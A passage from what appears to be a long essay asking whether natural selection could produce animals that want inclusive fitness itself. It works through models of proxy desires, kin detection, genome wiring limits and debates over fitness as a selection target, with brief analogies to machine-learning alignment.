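where γ is the discount on later reward. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential is 0 at the entrance to a corridor, 1 halfway along and 2 at the food. Each step forward earns 1 and each step back costs 1, so every route from the entrance to the food collects exactly 2 extra points, however much the agent wanders on the way. An amount that is the same for every route cannot change which route is best. With γ below 1, the potentials of the intermediate situations still cancel. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*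 also runs the other way: apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

An animal could in principle have a fitness-based reward with shaping rewards added. The added rewards would look like proxy desires but would not change the animal's best policy. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to think real proxy desires are different. First, shaping rewards have the same effect as different starting values for the agent's estimates, and that effect fades as the agent learns, whereas hunger and curiosity last for life. Second, in the long lives with empty boxes, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its influence had lasted until the food arrived.

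Shaping also cannot help an agent whose limits keep it from ever reaching the best policy. In the corridors with hidden worms, an agent that wanted only to eat got stuck because that was the best plan under its faulty model. Only a reward that changed its goal could get it moving.

### Offspring plus what ancestors learned

Rayo and Robson derive exactly how far an animal's desires should depart from a desire for offspring. They describe selection as "Nature", an employer who can choose what an employee wants but cannot tell the employee anything. The employer is a metaphor for the result of many generations of trial and error.

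In their simplest example, an individual has to choose an amount *x*, which could be how much fatty food to eat. The right amount is σ, which nobody observes directly. Fitness, meaning the number of offspring adjusted for quality, falls with the square of the error:

*y* = −(*x* − σ)²

There are two sources of evidence about σ. One is *s*, the amount that ancestral experience points to. The other is *t*, the individual's own estimate from local conditions. Each equals σ plus an independent random error, and the errors have variances *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ. With no other evidence, the best choice is the weighted average

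λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ = (1/*v*ₛ) / (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₜ)

So λ is the ancestral evidence's share of the total precision. An individual that wanted only offspring and knew both *s* and *t* would choose this amount. But animals are not born knowing *s*, and an individual that wants only offspring and knows only *t* chooses *x* = *t*.

Now suppose that the individual also dislikes departing from *s*, with a strength *k*, so that its utility is *y* − *k*(*x* − *s*)². It need not know why *s* is a good amount. Given *t*, its expected utility is

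−(*x* − *t*)² − *v*ₜ − *k*(*x* − *s*)²

This is highest where (*x* − *t*) + *k*(*x* − *s*) = 0, which gives *x* = (*t* + *ks*)/(1 + *k*). That matches the best choice if *k*/(1 + *k*) = λ, so *k* must be λ/(1 − λ). The best utility function is therefore

*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)²

If λ = 0.8, *s* = 10 and *t* = 5, then *k* is 4 and the individual chooses (5 + 40)/5 = 9, the best estimate from all the evidence. An individual that values only offspring chooses 5, which lowers its expected fitness by (9 − 5)² = 16.

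Rayo and Robson prove a theorem for a much wider class of cases. They assume, among other things, that an act has diminishing returns and that a higher σ makes a larger amount of it worthwhile. Individuals then make the best choice if their utility function has two parts, offspring and a term that depends only on the act and on *s*. For any amount *x*, there is one value of *t* that makes *x* the right choice. The extra term cancels the error that an individual with that *t* would make if it judged by offspring alone, so each individual stops at the right amount. Offspring alone is almost never the best utility function in this setting.

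The extra term shrinks as the individual's own information improves. If *v*ₛ stays at 1, the formulas give these values for *s* = 10 and *t* = 5:

| Variance of the individual's own estimate (*v*ₜ) | Strength of the extra desire (*k*) | Best choice | Average fitness lost by valuing only offspring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.05 | 0.0001 |

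The last column is an average over all possible values of *s* and *t*, so the first row shows 3.2, not 16.

In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson argue that the strength of a desire in their model depends on how ignorant the individual is of its significance, not on how much its object contributes to fitness. Their example is a hike across Baffin Island. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. There is seldom a good reason to approach a bear, so a strong inherited fear does little harm. Whether to cross a river depends on things that the hiker can see but the hiker's ancestors could not.

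The same desire does harm if the ancestral evidence goes out of date. If the environment changed so that the right amount was 5, the individual with *k* = 4 would still choose 9, while the one that valued only offspring would choose correctly. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism may no longer be the best under modern conditions, and mention contraception in particular.

Their result is also compatible with a fitness goal in an animal that has the right beliefs. An individual that valued only offspring, but was born believing that *s* was 10 and knowing how reliable that figure was, would also choose 9. Rayo and Robson dismiss such inborn knowledge as unrealistic. People seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, for example, but nobody is born knowing that compatibility matters for their children. If both designs did exist, they would lead to the same choices, and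 selection would favor neither. Rayo and Robson similarly argue that an inherited desire already led hunter-gatherers to the best choice that the evidence allowed, so there was no selection pressure to replace it.

The formula also does not show that people want offspring for their own sake. Because *y* depends on *x* and σ, the same utility function can be written without mentioning offspring.

### Cuckoo hosts and the cost of learning

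An animal that wants its own offspring to survive has to recognize them, and learning to do so can do its fitness more harm than good. Many birds that raise cuckoos are good at spotting a foreign egg, yet they still feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. *Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) describes a theoretical model that explains the difference.

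In the model, a bird learns what its eggs or chicks look like from its first brood. Learning to recognize eggs this way is fairly safe, because even if a cuckoo has laid in the nest, the bird's own eggs are there too and it learns to accept them all. But a newly hatched common cuckoo throws the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. A bird with a cuckoo in its first nest would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and would then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

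A simple calculation shows how strongly this counts against learning. Suppose a bird breeds three times, each brood of its own produces three chicks, and cuckoos take over a share *p* of nests. A bird that learns from its first brood has probability *p* of learning the wrong lesson and losing its own later broods, which loses it an average of *p* × 2(1 − *p*) × 3 chicks. With probability 1 − *p*, it learns the right lesson and can reject later cuckoos. If each rejection is worth *b* chicks, the average gain is (1 − *p*) × 2*p* × *b*. The loss and gain are equal when *b* is 3, whatever the value of *p*. Rejecting a cuckoo chick would therefore have to be worth a whole brood, but by then the bird's own brood is dead and rejection can save only time and effort.

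So a bird that feeds whatever begs in its nest can leave more descendants than one that tries to learn which chicks are its own. The model also fits the fact that hosts reject foreign chicks mostly in species where the intruder grows up alongside the host's young, so a parent sees both.

The evidence from common cuckoos is less clear. Reed warblers desert about 15% of cuckoo chicks. Grim and colleagues suggest that hosts could do this without recognising the chick, by following a rule such as abandoning a nest that has needed food for unusually long. Some biologists think hosts feed cuckoos because a defence has not yet had time to evolve. If they are right, feeding the cuckoo is a mistake that lowers the host's fitness, and the case does not support the idea that a cruder desire serves fitness better.

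### The reply from better knowledge

In each of these models, proxy desires serve fitness better than a fitness goal because the agent lacks some knowledge or ability. Singh and colleagues accept that the agents with the boxes would have reached the best policy from a simple fitness-based reward if they had lived long enough in a stable world and had a good enough learning method. The taste for novelty was useless to an agent that could plan eight steps ahead. Rayo and Robson's extra term disappears as the individual's own estimate becomes exact, and so does the best liking in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. Someone who expects continued selection to produce a fitness goal can therefore accept all these results as describing animals so far.

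Planners can also overcome some of the limits by sharing what they know. A person has too few children to learn from, but medical records cover millions of births, and a nutritionist can tell someone about vitamin A in a minute. This information can guide behavior as inherited desires do, and people can correct it when the environment changes.

However, a human life is a much harder planning problem than a grid where eight steps are enough. Choosing a friend or making a trade can affect how many grandchildren someone has in ways that no record covers. Sorg and colleagues also expect a separate reward to help most at an intermediate level of ability, and to stop helping only near the lowest and highest levels. If that holds for animals, the first improvements in planning would make proxy desires more valuable, and only much later ones would make them a burden. None of these models shows where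 humans fall in that range.

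## The view that genes cannot specify fitness as a goal

The models that favor proxy desires assume that selection could have produced either those desires or a fitness goal. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that genes cannot build an animal that wants inclusive fitness. If they are right, no such animal ever exists to compete with its neighbors, so it doesn't matter how many descendants it would have left.

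### Adaptation-executers

The argument began as a criticism of researchers who explained human behavior by its present effect on reproduction. Austin Hughes, for example, wrote in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings, work out which strategy will maximize their inclusive fitness and adopt it. The anthropologist Symons objected in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that such research does not start from a well-formed hypothesis about the design of the mind and could not test one. It measures adaptiveness, which is how much a behavior raises fitness now, whereas an adaptation is a recurring design feature that spread because it solved a problem for the animal's ancestors.

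Tooby and Cosmides (1990) also argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that because an animal's genes are fixed at conception, selection in the present can only change later generations. An animal's behavior today results from mechanisms that past selection built and from its current situation. If that behavior still raises fitness, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant ways.

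Tooby and Cosmides (1992) therefore argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". To explain why a woman called Susan salts her eggs, they would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Some mechanisms do pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect these to be goals like staying warm or protecting an infant.

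Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, applies the idea to taste. Leaves and nuts reliably gave human ancestors micronutrients that bread lacks, but bread doesn't taste worse for lacking them. Yudkowsky compares this with a screwdriver, which does not change shape when it meets the wrong kind of screw. The screwdriver's purpose was in the designer's mind and is not an extra part of the tool.

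Some readers object that the slogan presents a false choice. Deep Blue only executed instructions, but it also chose the moves that led to the positions it scored highest. Similarly, an animal could both execute its adaptations and maximize its expected fitness if one of those adaptations were a fitness goal. The objection is right about the slogan, so the case against a fitness goal depends on the reasons for thinking that no adaptation could be one.

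### Fitness gives no signal

One reason is that an animal cannot observe its fitness when it acts. Receptors in the skin respond to warmth within seconds, so an animal can quickly tell whether it is satisfying a desire for warmth. Births come much too late to provide this kind of feedback, and inclusive fitness also depends on births to relatives who live elsewhere. Paul Turke and Richard Alexander had suggested that conscious planning allows people to maximize fitness even in new circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an adaptation. But a planner needs goals and ways to recognize when it has reached them, and they argue that these must rely on cues that correlated with fitness in ancestral environments.

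This reasoning rules out a reward that fitness itself triggers, but not a goal about something unobservable. People can want their great-grandchildren to prosper, although they will never meet most of them. An account of such goals must explain how genes could produce one when nothing in the animal's experience shows that it has been fulfilled.

Tooby and Cosmides also argue that no cue can guide an animal towards fitness in every environment. For most of human history, children who grew up in the same household were usually siblings, so losing sexual interest in childhood companions prevented inbreeding. On an Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together, the same rule made people lose sexual interest in unrelated companions. The rule would not prevent incest between siblings who grew up apart. Tooby and Cosmides argue that, across all possible environments, any cue could accompany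 any outcome, so an animal following a rule designed for all of them could learn nothing from any cue and would have to choose at random. They conclude that the idea of an all-purpose fitness-maximizer is incoherent.

That conclusion is too strong if it is about goals. No rule finds warmth in every possible environment either, but animals still want to be warm. The argument shows a limit on how reliably an animal can achieve any goal. That limit is a bigger problem for a fitness goal than for a desire for warmth, though, because an animal that looks for warmth in the wrong place soon feels cold and can try somewhere else.

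The other reason is that, as *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. The concept is also subtle. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, but this does not make a chimpanzee a closer relative than a sister, because relatedness concerns only the genes that vary within a population.

Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness is only two or three human generations old, but the trait with a 1% advantage in the earlier example took about 1,400 generations to spread. A complex adaptation requires several genes to spread, and Tooby and Cosmides think the last 50,000 generations matter a hundred times more than the last 500. So selection cannot yet have favored a liking for a concept that people learn from biology books.

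The concept of inclusive fitness is new, but that would matter less if genes could build it into the brain. Selection built eyes before anyone understood optics. Tooby and Cosmides suspect, however, that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". They give little support for such a broad claim, and Yudkowsky accepts that an animal with such a goal is possible in principle. Biologists can already represent inclusive fitness well enough to calculate with it. The harder problem is how an inherited mechanism could connect a desire to that representation.

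### A concept without an address

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Turner (2022) states this problem in terms of the brain's wiring, using the fear of death as an example. A simple way to make people fear death would be an inherited circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. The circuit would need an input from the cells that represent death. But people learn the concept of death, probably in the cortex, and Turner thinks the cortex probably starts with random connections. Which cells come to represent death therefore depends on each person's development, and the genes are fixed before then. Even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person.

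Sensory signals do not have this problem. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so genes could specify a circuit that takes those signals and produces reward in response to cute faces. Turner infers that genes can specify fairly simple machinery of this kind, but not a detector for thoughts about one's family or for the belief that somebody has higher status. The same problem would apply to a detector for thoughts about inclusive fitness.

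Turner's argument is hard to reconcile with the one from evolutionary psychology, although both make an inherited fitness goal unlikely. Tooby and Cosmides expect selection to have built hundreds or even tens of thousands of adaptations, including mechanisms that detect situations as abstract as a mate's infidelity. Turner's argument implies that genes cannot specify many of these directly. If Tooby and Cosmides are right that they exist, genes have some way to target abstract concepts, and the wiring problem alone cannot rule out a fitness goal.

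Turner disputes the suggestion that similar experience puts learned concepts in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, replying that people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would not connect to that concept in their brains, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do.

Genes might also find a concept without specifying where in the brain it will form. Suppose inherited circuits contained ten crude outlines of a snake and, once the brain had matured, strengthened their connections with whichever cells responded to all ten. Those cells would probably be the ones that represent the concept of a snake. Turner considers workarounds like this unlikely. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022. He raised it to 30% in October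 2024, after researchers found a way to confine some of what an artificial network learns to chosen parts of the network.

People do fear death and love their families, so inherited mechanisms must somehow lead to these attitudes. Turner calls this a huge puzzle. His argument makes it unlikely that genes specify the attitudes directly, but it leaves open how much genes can achieve indirectly.

### Crude cues that train predictors

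The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an indirect way for genes to shape motives. In his account, genes largely specify the circuits of the brainstem and hypothalamus, while the cortex learns nearly everything it represents. The inherited circuits include crude detectors for things like sudden looming movements or sweet tastes. When a detector triggers a reaction, the reaction also trains a predictor, which learns to anticipate it from whatever is active in the cortex. Later, a thought alone can trigger the reaction.

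A simple learning rule shows how this gets round the lack of an address. Let the prediction be the sum of the weights of all the concepts that are active at the moment. After each event, the weight of every active concept changes as follows:

new weight = old weight + α × (reaction − prediction)

Suppose the weights start at zero, α is 0.5, and the reaction is 1 when an inherited detector responds to something small and scuttling. A child sees a spider in a cellar, which activates the concepts "spider" and "cellar", and both weights rise to 0.5. On the next visit there is no spider. The prediction is 0.5 but there is no reaction, so the weight of "cellar" falls to 0.25. Another spider in the cellar raises the weights to 0.625 for "spider" and 0.375 for "cellar". If the two kinds of visit keep alternating, the weight of "spider" approaches 1 and that of "cellar" approaches 0. The mere mention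 of a spider then frightens the child. The concept "spider" gained this weight because it best predicted the reaction, without any gene specifying where the concept would be.

A commenter on Turner's essay similarly argues that evolution built control circuits long before the cortex, and that newer brain areas learn partly by predicting signals from the body. For example, imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers fear responses that evolved much earlier. Turner replied that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

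On this account, a small inherited mechanism can produce elaborate desires. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 critique of views like Turner's, guesses that describing the inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or roughly 4 billion connections per gene. The genome still has room for a fitness goal, since "Count surviving offspring and weight them by relatedness" is a very short instruction. The difficulty is connecting its terms to anything the brain contains.

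A predictor cannot supply that connection by itself, because it learns from the inherited reaction, not from fitness. It attaches the reaction to whichever concept best predicts it. An inherited response to large eyes and round faces could therefore lead to a love of babies, but also of puppies and dolls. The inherited cues could produce a desire for kin only if they distinguished kin from everyone else.

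### How people detect siblings

People do seem to have such cues. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides asked participants about their childhoods with each sibling. They tested two possible cues to relatedness, how many years the two had lived together while growing up and whether the participant had seen their own mother caring for the sibling as a newborn.

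The researchers tested whether these cues predicted how participants treated and thought about their siblings. To measure altruism, they asked about favors and willingness to donate a kidney. They also asked how disgusting participants found the idea of sex with the sibling, and how wrong they considered sibling incest among other people. If the brain estimates relatedness and uses that estimate both for helping and for avoiding incest, the same cues should predict all of these responses.

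Participants who had seen their mother caring for their newborn sibling showed high altruism and strong aversion, however long they had lived with that sibling. Among those who had not, both rose with the years they had lived together. Most of these participants were judging an older sibling, whose infancy they could not have seen. The researchers concluded that the brain computes a single estimate of relatedness, which they call a kinship index, for each familiar person.

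People who live together longer have more time to become friends, which could explain the result for altruism, but familiarity does not obviously explain why the same years predict sexual aversion, or why they stop mattering when a participant has seen the mother with the newborn. The participants also knew who their siblings were, but if this knowledge were what mattered, years together should have made little difference between one full sibling and another. The data are still correlations between people's reports, and they do not show how the brain computes the estimate.

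The sight of one's mother with a newborn is a very good cue, because it almost guarantees that the two children are at least half-siblings. With a probability *p* of a shared father, their average relatedness is

*r* = 1/4 + *p*/4

For instance, *r* is 0.45 if *p* is 0.8. If helping has *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, as in the earlier bird example, someone who relies on the average helps every such sibling, because 0.45 × 3 is 1.35, which is more than 1. They gain 0.5 from helping each full sibling and lose 0.25 from helping each half-sibling, for an average gain of 0.35. Someone who could tell the two apart would help only the full siblings and gain 0.4 on average, so the cue here provides seven-eighths of the gain that exact knowledge would.

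Elsewhere the cues do worse:

| Relationship | True relatedness | What the two cues indicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical twin | 1 | An ordinary sibling |
| Father's child who grew up in another household | 1/4 | A stranger |
| Adopted child who shared the household for years | 0 or close to it | A sibling |

If someone learns as an adult that their sister was adopted, a fitness goal would give them a reason to help her less, but an estimate of relatedness based on childhood cues need not change. Selection has thus produced a mechanism that behaves much as if it measured relatedness in ordinary families, but gives the wrong result when the cues are misleading.

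The findings also suggest that inherited mechanisms can make use of some learned concepts. To use the maternal cue, a child must already recognize its mother, and no gene can specify her face. Tooby and Cosmides suggest defining "mother" by relationship, as the woman who nursed and looked after the child in infancy. Rats also use a relational cue when they choose food. They will eat a new food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it elsewhere on that rat's body. One cue can also build on another. A child can identify its mother by nursing, and then identify a sibling as a newborn that she nurses. Byrnes's account requires this kind of indirect access to learned concepts, although the concepts in these examples are still close to what a child can see.

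### Two routes to an inherited goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways the objective that shapes an agent can become the agent's own goal. The paper is about machine learning, but it uses human evolution as a comparison, and the distinction fits inherited desires well. The shaping process can build the objective directly into the agent. Alternatively, the agent can learn about the objective as part of its general knowledge of the world, and the process can then make it care about whatever that knowledge describes, so that its goal is a pointer to its own model. The second way is easier when the agent would learn a good model anyway, because then only the pointer has to be added.

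Newly hatched geese have a simple pointer. As Tooby and Cosmides describe it, a gosling forms a template of the first large moving thing it meets that stays nearby for long enough. The rule contains no description of a goose, so the gosling has to learn what its mother looks like, and it becomes attached to whatever matches the template. Goslings that hatched in front of the biologist Konrad Lorenz followed him instead.

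A fitness goal built in directly would require inherited sensors for relatedness and an inherited way of totaling births. The apparent preference for the smell of compatible mates suggests that people have some sensor for genetic difference, but smell compares only a few genes, and only in people nearby. A sensor like this could not count the children of a brother who had moved away. A pointer looks more promising because people can learn from one another about absent relatives and future generations.

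### Pointing at descendants

A pointer to descendants has the advantage of using an old concept. People could think about their children's children long before they knew about genes, and stories about ancestors are common. A heritable change would have to make people value this concept for itself. The obvious candidates are changes to reactions that already accompany parenthood, such as the pleasure of holding one's own newborn.

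The learning rule from the spider example shows what is likely to go wrong. Suppose a parent has raised only their own child, so "child in my care" and "my descendant" have always been active together. The reaction has a strength of 1, and the two weights have grown to 0.5 each. The parent now adopts a baby. Holding the baby produces the full reaction but activates only "child in my care", whose weight rises to 0.75. Later, the parent thinks about a grandchild who lives far away. "My descendant" is active, but with no baby to hold there is no reaction, so its weight falls to 0.25. Experience has shifted the parent's affection from the concept that is closer to fitness to the one that predicts the cue.

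Selection could change this outcome by improving the cues, as it apparently did for siblings. It could also make the predictor stop learning after an early period, as in goslings, so that "my descendant" kept its weight of 0.5 and a distant grandchild still mattered to the person. But if every predictor stopped learning early, the same person might never lose a childhood fear of a harmless dog.

A third possibility relies on other people's praise and shame, which are powerful reward signals and can accompany a word as easily as a sight. In a community that honors long family lines, a child may hear approval whenever somebody mentions descendants, including those not yet born. The child could come to value descendants for their own sake, even though its genes specify only a sensitivity to approval. A gene that increased this sensitivity would then strengthen the desire for descendants. But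 in a community that honors celibacy, the same gene would strengthen the desire to be celibate. The gene would spread only if communities praised what serves fitness often enough.

### Pointing at gene copies

The same methods work much less well for "gene copies". Until recently, nobody had the concept, so a mutation could not have made people value gene copies by attaching value to a concept they had learned. Even now, children usually form their strongest attachments years before they hear of genes, and some people never learn the concept well.

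No known bodily reaction tracks gene copies when relatedness doesn't match who lives together. The children of someone's identical twin are as closely related to that person as their own children are, since the twins have the same genes. A person who wanted gene copies for their own sake would value the two sets of children equally, apart from differences in how many children each child could go on to have. But a person raises their own children and may see their twin's only on holidays, so their inherited reactions would favor the children at home. To correct this, a heritable change would have to supply a signal for relatedness that did not depend on who lived with whom, and the body has no known sensor for that.

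Social approval could lead people to value even copies of their genes. If a society honored sperm donors and admired people for the number of their genetic offspring, some children might grow up wanting that number to be high for its own sake. Their genes would contribute no more to this goal than genes contribute to the desire to be a poet in a society that honors poets. Selection could still favor children who learned the goal more readily, but only while the society kept teaching it.

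## The view that there is no single fitness target to track

The question of whether animals could evolve to want inclusive fitness presupposes that inclusive fitness is a definite quantity and that selection always favors more of it, which some critics deny. They argue that selection favors particular traits, that these traits keep changing, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favors the traits spreading at the time. Biologists also disagree about whether an individual has any quantity that it could maximize. Economists have shown that an animal that wants only fitness can end up with less of it if others can see what it wants.

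### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala (2023) makes this argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths. A single gene, with a pale version and a dark version, sets their color. All 36 moths with two pale copies look pale enough to breed, as do 36 of the 48 with one copy of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If every chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 pale copies in the first generation become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The pale version therefore has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5.

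These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favored pale moths. Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness, because whichever color the breeder favored would have had the higher number.

Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until factory soot blackened some cities. Birds then found the pale moths more easily, and dark ones spread. When the pollution declined, pale moths became common again. On Sotala's account, selection favored different colors at different times, and "fitness" was just the name for whatever advantage each color had at the time.

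Philosophers of biology have made similar points. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a division in the literature between definitions that require differences in fitness and those that require a trait to play a causal role. Sotala's argument belongs with the second group.

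Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. Sotala takes an example from a textbook, in which some fruiting bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbors. These invented numbers of surviving seedlings show how it works:

| | Among bushes | Among trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bush leaves | 10 | 3 |
| A tree leaves | 12 | 6 |

A tree does better than a bush whatever its neighbors are, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, the average number of seedlings has fallen from 10 to 6, because the trees shade each other and spend energy on wood instead of fruit.

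In some bacteria, selection favors traits in a repeating cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it, and later the antidote too. The population is then defenseless, and making the toxin is an advantage again. The LessWrong user tailcalled, in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, adds that the apparent target also depends on which organisms one counts, since bacteria and trees make up much more of life than people do.

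Sotala contrasts this with training a program to classify pictures, where the designers select for correct classification throughout. If evolution is any guide, such a program should be more likely to do what its designers selected it for than an animal is to pursue fitness. The post's alternative title is *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Sotala expects evolved minds to want the specific things that selection favored, such as living children, but sees no reason to expect them to want fitness.

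### Objections to the argument

The commenter leogao agrees with most of Sotala's facts but thinks the breeder and the birds differ in an important way. The breeder could pick a color at random and then ensure that moths of that color had more offspring. Nobody picked a color in the sooty cities, where dark moths spread because being dark helped them survive, and stopped spreading when it no longer did. Survival and reproduction explain why the favored color changed each time it did, which a list of favored colors does not.

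leogao also denies that a changing set of favored traits is peculiar to evolution. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trains against other versions of itself, a tactic that beats weak opponents may win games early on and lose them later. Sotala replies that winning always means holding more territory, so training keeps pushing the program towards the same thing, while selection pushed the bacteria towards making a toxin and then towards not making it. But leogao thinks that reproducing always looks like having many children in just the way that winning always looks like having more territory.

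Another commenter says that ordinary game theory covers the example of the trees, because a player who gains by hurting others is still maximizing something, even if everyone ends up worse off. A further objection is that the trait-by-trait description may be impossible to refute, since one can say that evolution selected for whatever features people turn out to have.

Sotala's argument has another gap, because selection can favor the same goal in environments where it favors different traits. Snowshoe hares grow white coats for winter and brown ones for summer. Selection favors each color in its season, but it also favors a single disposition to switch between them. A goal can work like that disposition. If a moth wanted descendants and could choose its own color, it would choose to be pale in clean woods, dark in sooty ones and pale again in the breeder's cages. Selection would favor this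 goal in all three places.

So changing traits do not show that there is nothing for a goal to track. Sotala is right that nobody should expect an animal to want fitness merely because "evolution optimizes for fitness". Selection works on the variants that exist in the circumstances of the time, which can easily produce many separate desires. If a fitness goal arose, selection would favor it only if animals with that goal left more descendants, which would depend partly on what exactly they were trying to maximize.

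### Does an individual have a quantity to maximize?

Many biologists go beyond Hamilton's rule and hold that selection shapes individuals to act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness. Alan Grafen tried to prove this in *Optimization of Inclusive Fitness* (2006). In his model, each individual has a set of possible acts, and its optimization problem is to choose the one that maximizes its inclusive fitness. He showed that if every individual does so, selection causes no further change and no available variant can spread. He also showed the converse, that if both these conditions hold, every individual is maximizing its inclusive fitness. The proof assumes that each individual's effects on its own and others' offspring simply add up.

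In *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013), Stuart West and Andy Gardner argue that inclusive fitness is the right quantity for individuals to look designed to maximize. Their reason is that an individual can only look designed to maximize something it controls. An animal does not control the help it gets from its neighbors, and inclusive fitness excludes that help. They do not claim that animals reach the maximum.

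Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak take the opposite view in their 2016 paper, *There Is No Inclusive Fitness at the Level of the Individual*. Calculating an individual's inclusive fitness requires dividing every animal's offspring into portions caused by particular individuals, which they argue is often impossible. Suppose two wolves can kill an elk together but not alone, and the meat lets each raise two extra pups. If either wolf had stayed away, there would be four fewer pups, so each wolf seems to have caused all four. Adding these together gives eight extra pups, but there are only four.

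Defenders of inclusive fitness can use average effects instead. If one wolf in ten is willing to hunt and partners meet at random, willingness to hunt adds 0.4 pups on average, because nine times in ten the partner does not turn up. If nine in ten are willing, it adds 3.6. This gives every wolf a number, but the number for the same behavior rises ninefold as the behavior spreads, so selection is not moving the population up a fixed scale. It may favor hunting when hunting is common but remove it when it is rare.

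Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions instead defend the "folk definition" of inclusive fitness, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Organisms aim to maximise inclusive fitness* (2019). This definition adds up all of an individual's offspring, including those that exist only because others helped, and the individual's effects on its relatives' offspring. Wild and West reject this sum because it counts help twice. Fromhage and Jennions use mathematical arguments and simulations to show that the objections no longer hold if one considers the combined effects of many genes in a given social environment. Jennions gives the example of a queen bee. If biologists credited her only with the offspring she could raise without her workers, they could not explain why her body is specialized for laying eggs. Wild and West published their criticism seven years later, so both definitions still have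 supporters.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks more generally when it makes sense to treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal. He requires unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Most organisms meet this condition fairly well, but not completely. House mice sometimes carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype, which impairs sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of half. Males with two copies die before birth or are sterile. Because the t-haplotype spreads by harming the mouse's other genes, no single goal would serve both.

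This dispute is mainly about what selection does to populations, and it is a weaker objection to the possibility of a fitness goal. A wolf that wanted inclusive fitness would predict what its partner was going to do, then compare how many pups there would be, weighted by relatedness, if it joined the hunt and if it stayed away. It would not have to divide the credit for the pups, and the comparison would have an answer even when the effects are not additive. But selection does not always favor the act that comes out best in this comparison, and the difference matters most when animals respond to each other's goals or share genes.

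### When others can see what an animal wants

A goal can lead an animal to make worse choices and still bring it more fitness because of how other animals react to it, as Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show in *What to maximize if you must*. The earlier claim that no change of goals could help an animal with a fitness goal overlooks these reactions.

A simplified version of their example has two neighbors foraging in the same patch. They choose efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, and each unit of effort yields less as the total rises. The fitness of the first is

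*x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

and the formula for the second is the same with the efforts swapped. An animal that wants only fitness does best to choose half of 12 minus its neighbor's effort. If both do this, both choose 4 and get 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose that the first animal overvalues foraging and acts as if 12 were 15. Its neighbor sees this and expects it to forage hard whatever happens, so the neighbor does best to hold back. The first animal chooses 6 and the neighbor chooses 3. But if the neighbor cannot see what the first animal wants, it still chooses 4, and the first animal has nothing to gain from its bias:

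| | Efforts | Fitness of first animal | Fitness of neighbor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both want only fitness | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First animal visibly overvalues foraging | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 |
| First animal overvalues foraging, neighbor cannot see it | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 | 10 |

In both of the last two cases, the biased animal forages more than is good for it. For example, when its neighbor's effort is 3, it would do better with an effort of 4.5 than with 6. It comes out ahead in the middle row only because its neighbor forages less in response.

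Heifetz and colleagues show that this happens very widely. Let τ be the strength of a bias, with τ = 0 for an animal that wants only fitness. A small bias changes the first animal's fitness, π, at the rate

(∂π/∂*x*₁)(d*x*₁/dτ) + (∂π/∂*x*₂)(d*x*₂/dτ)

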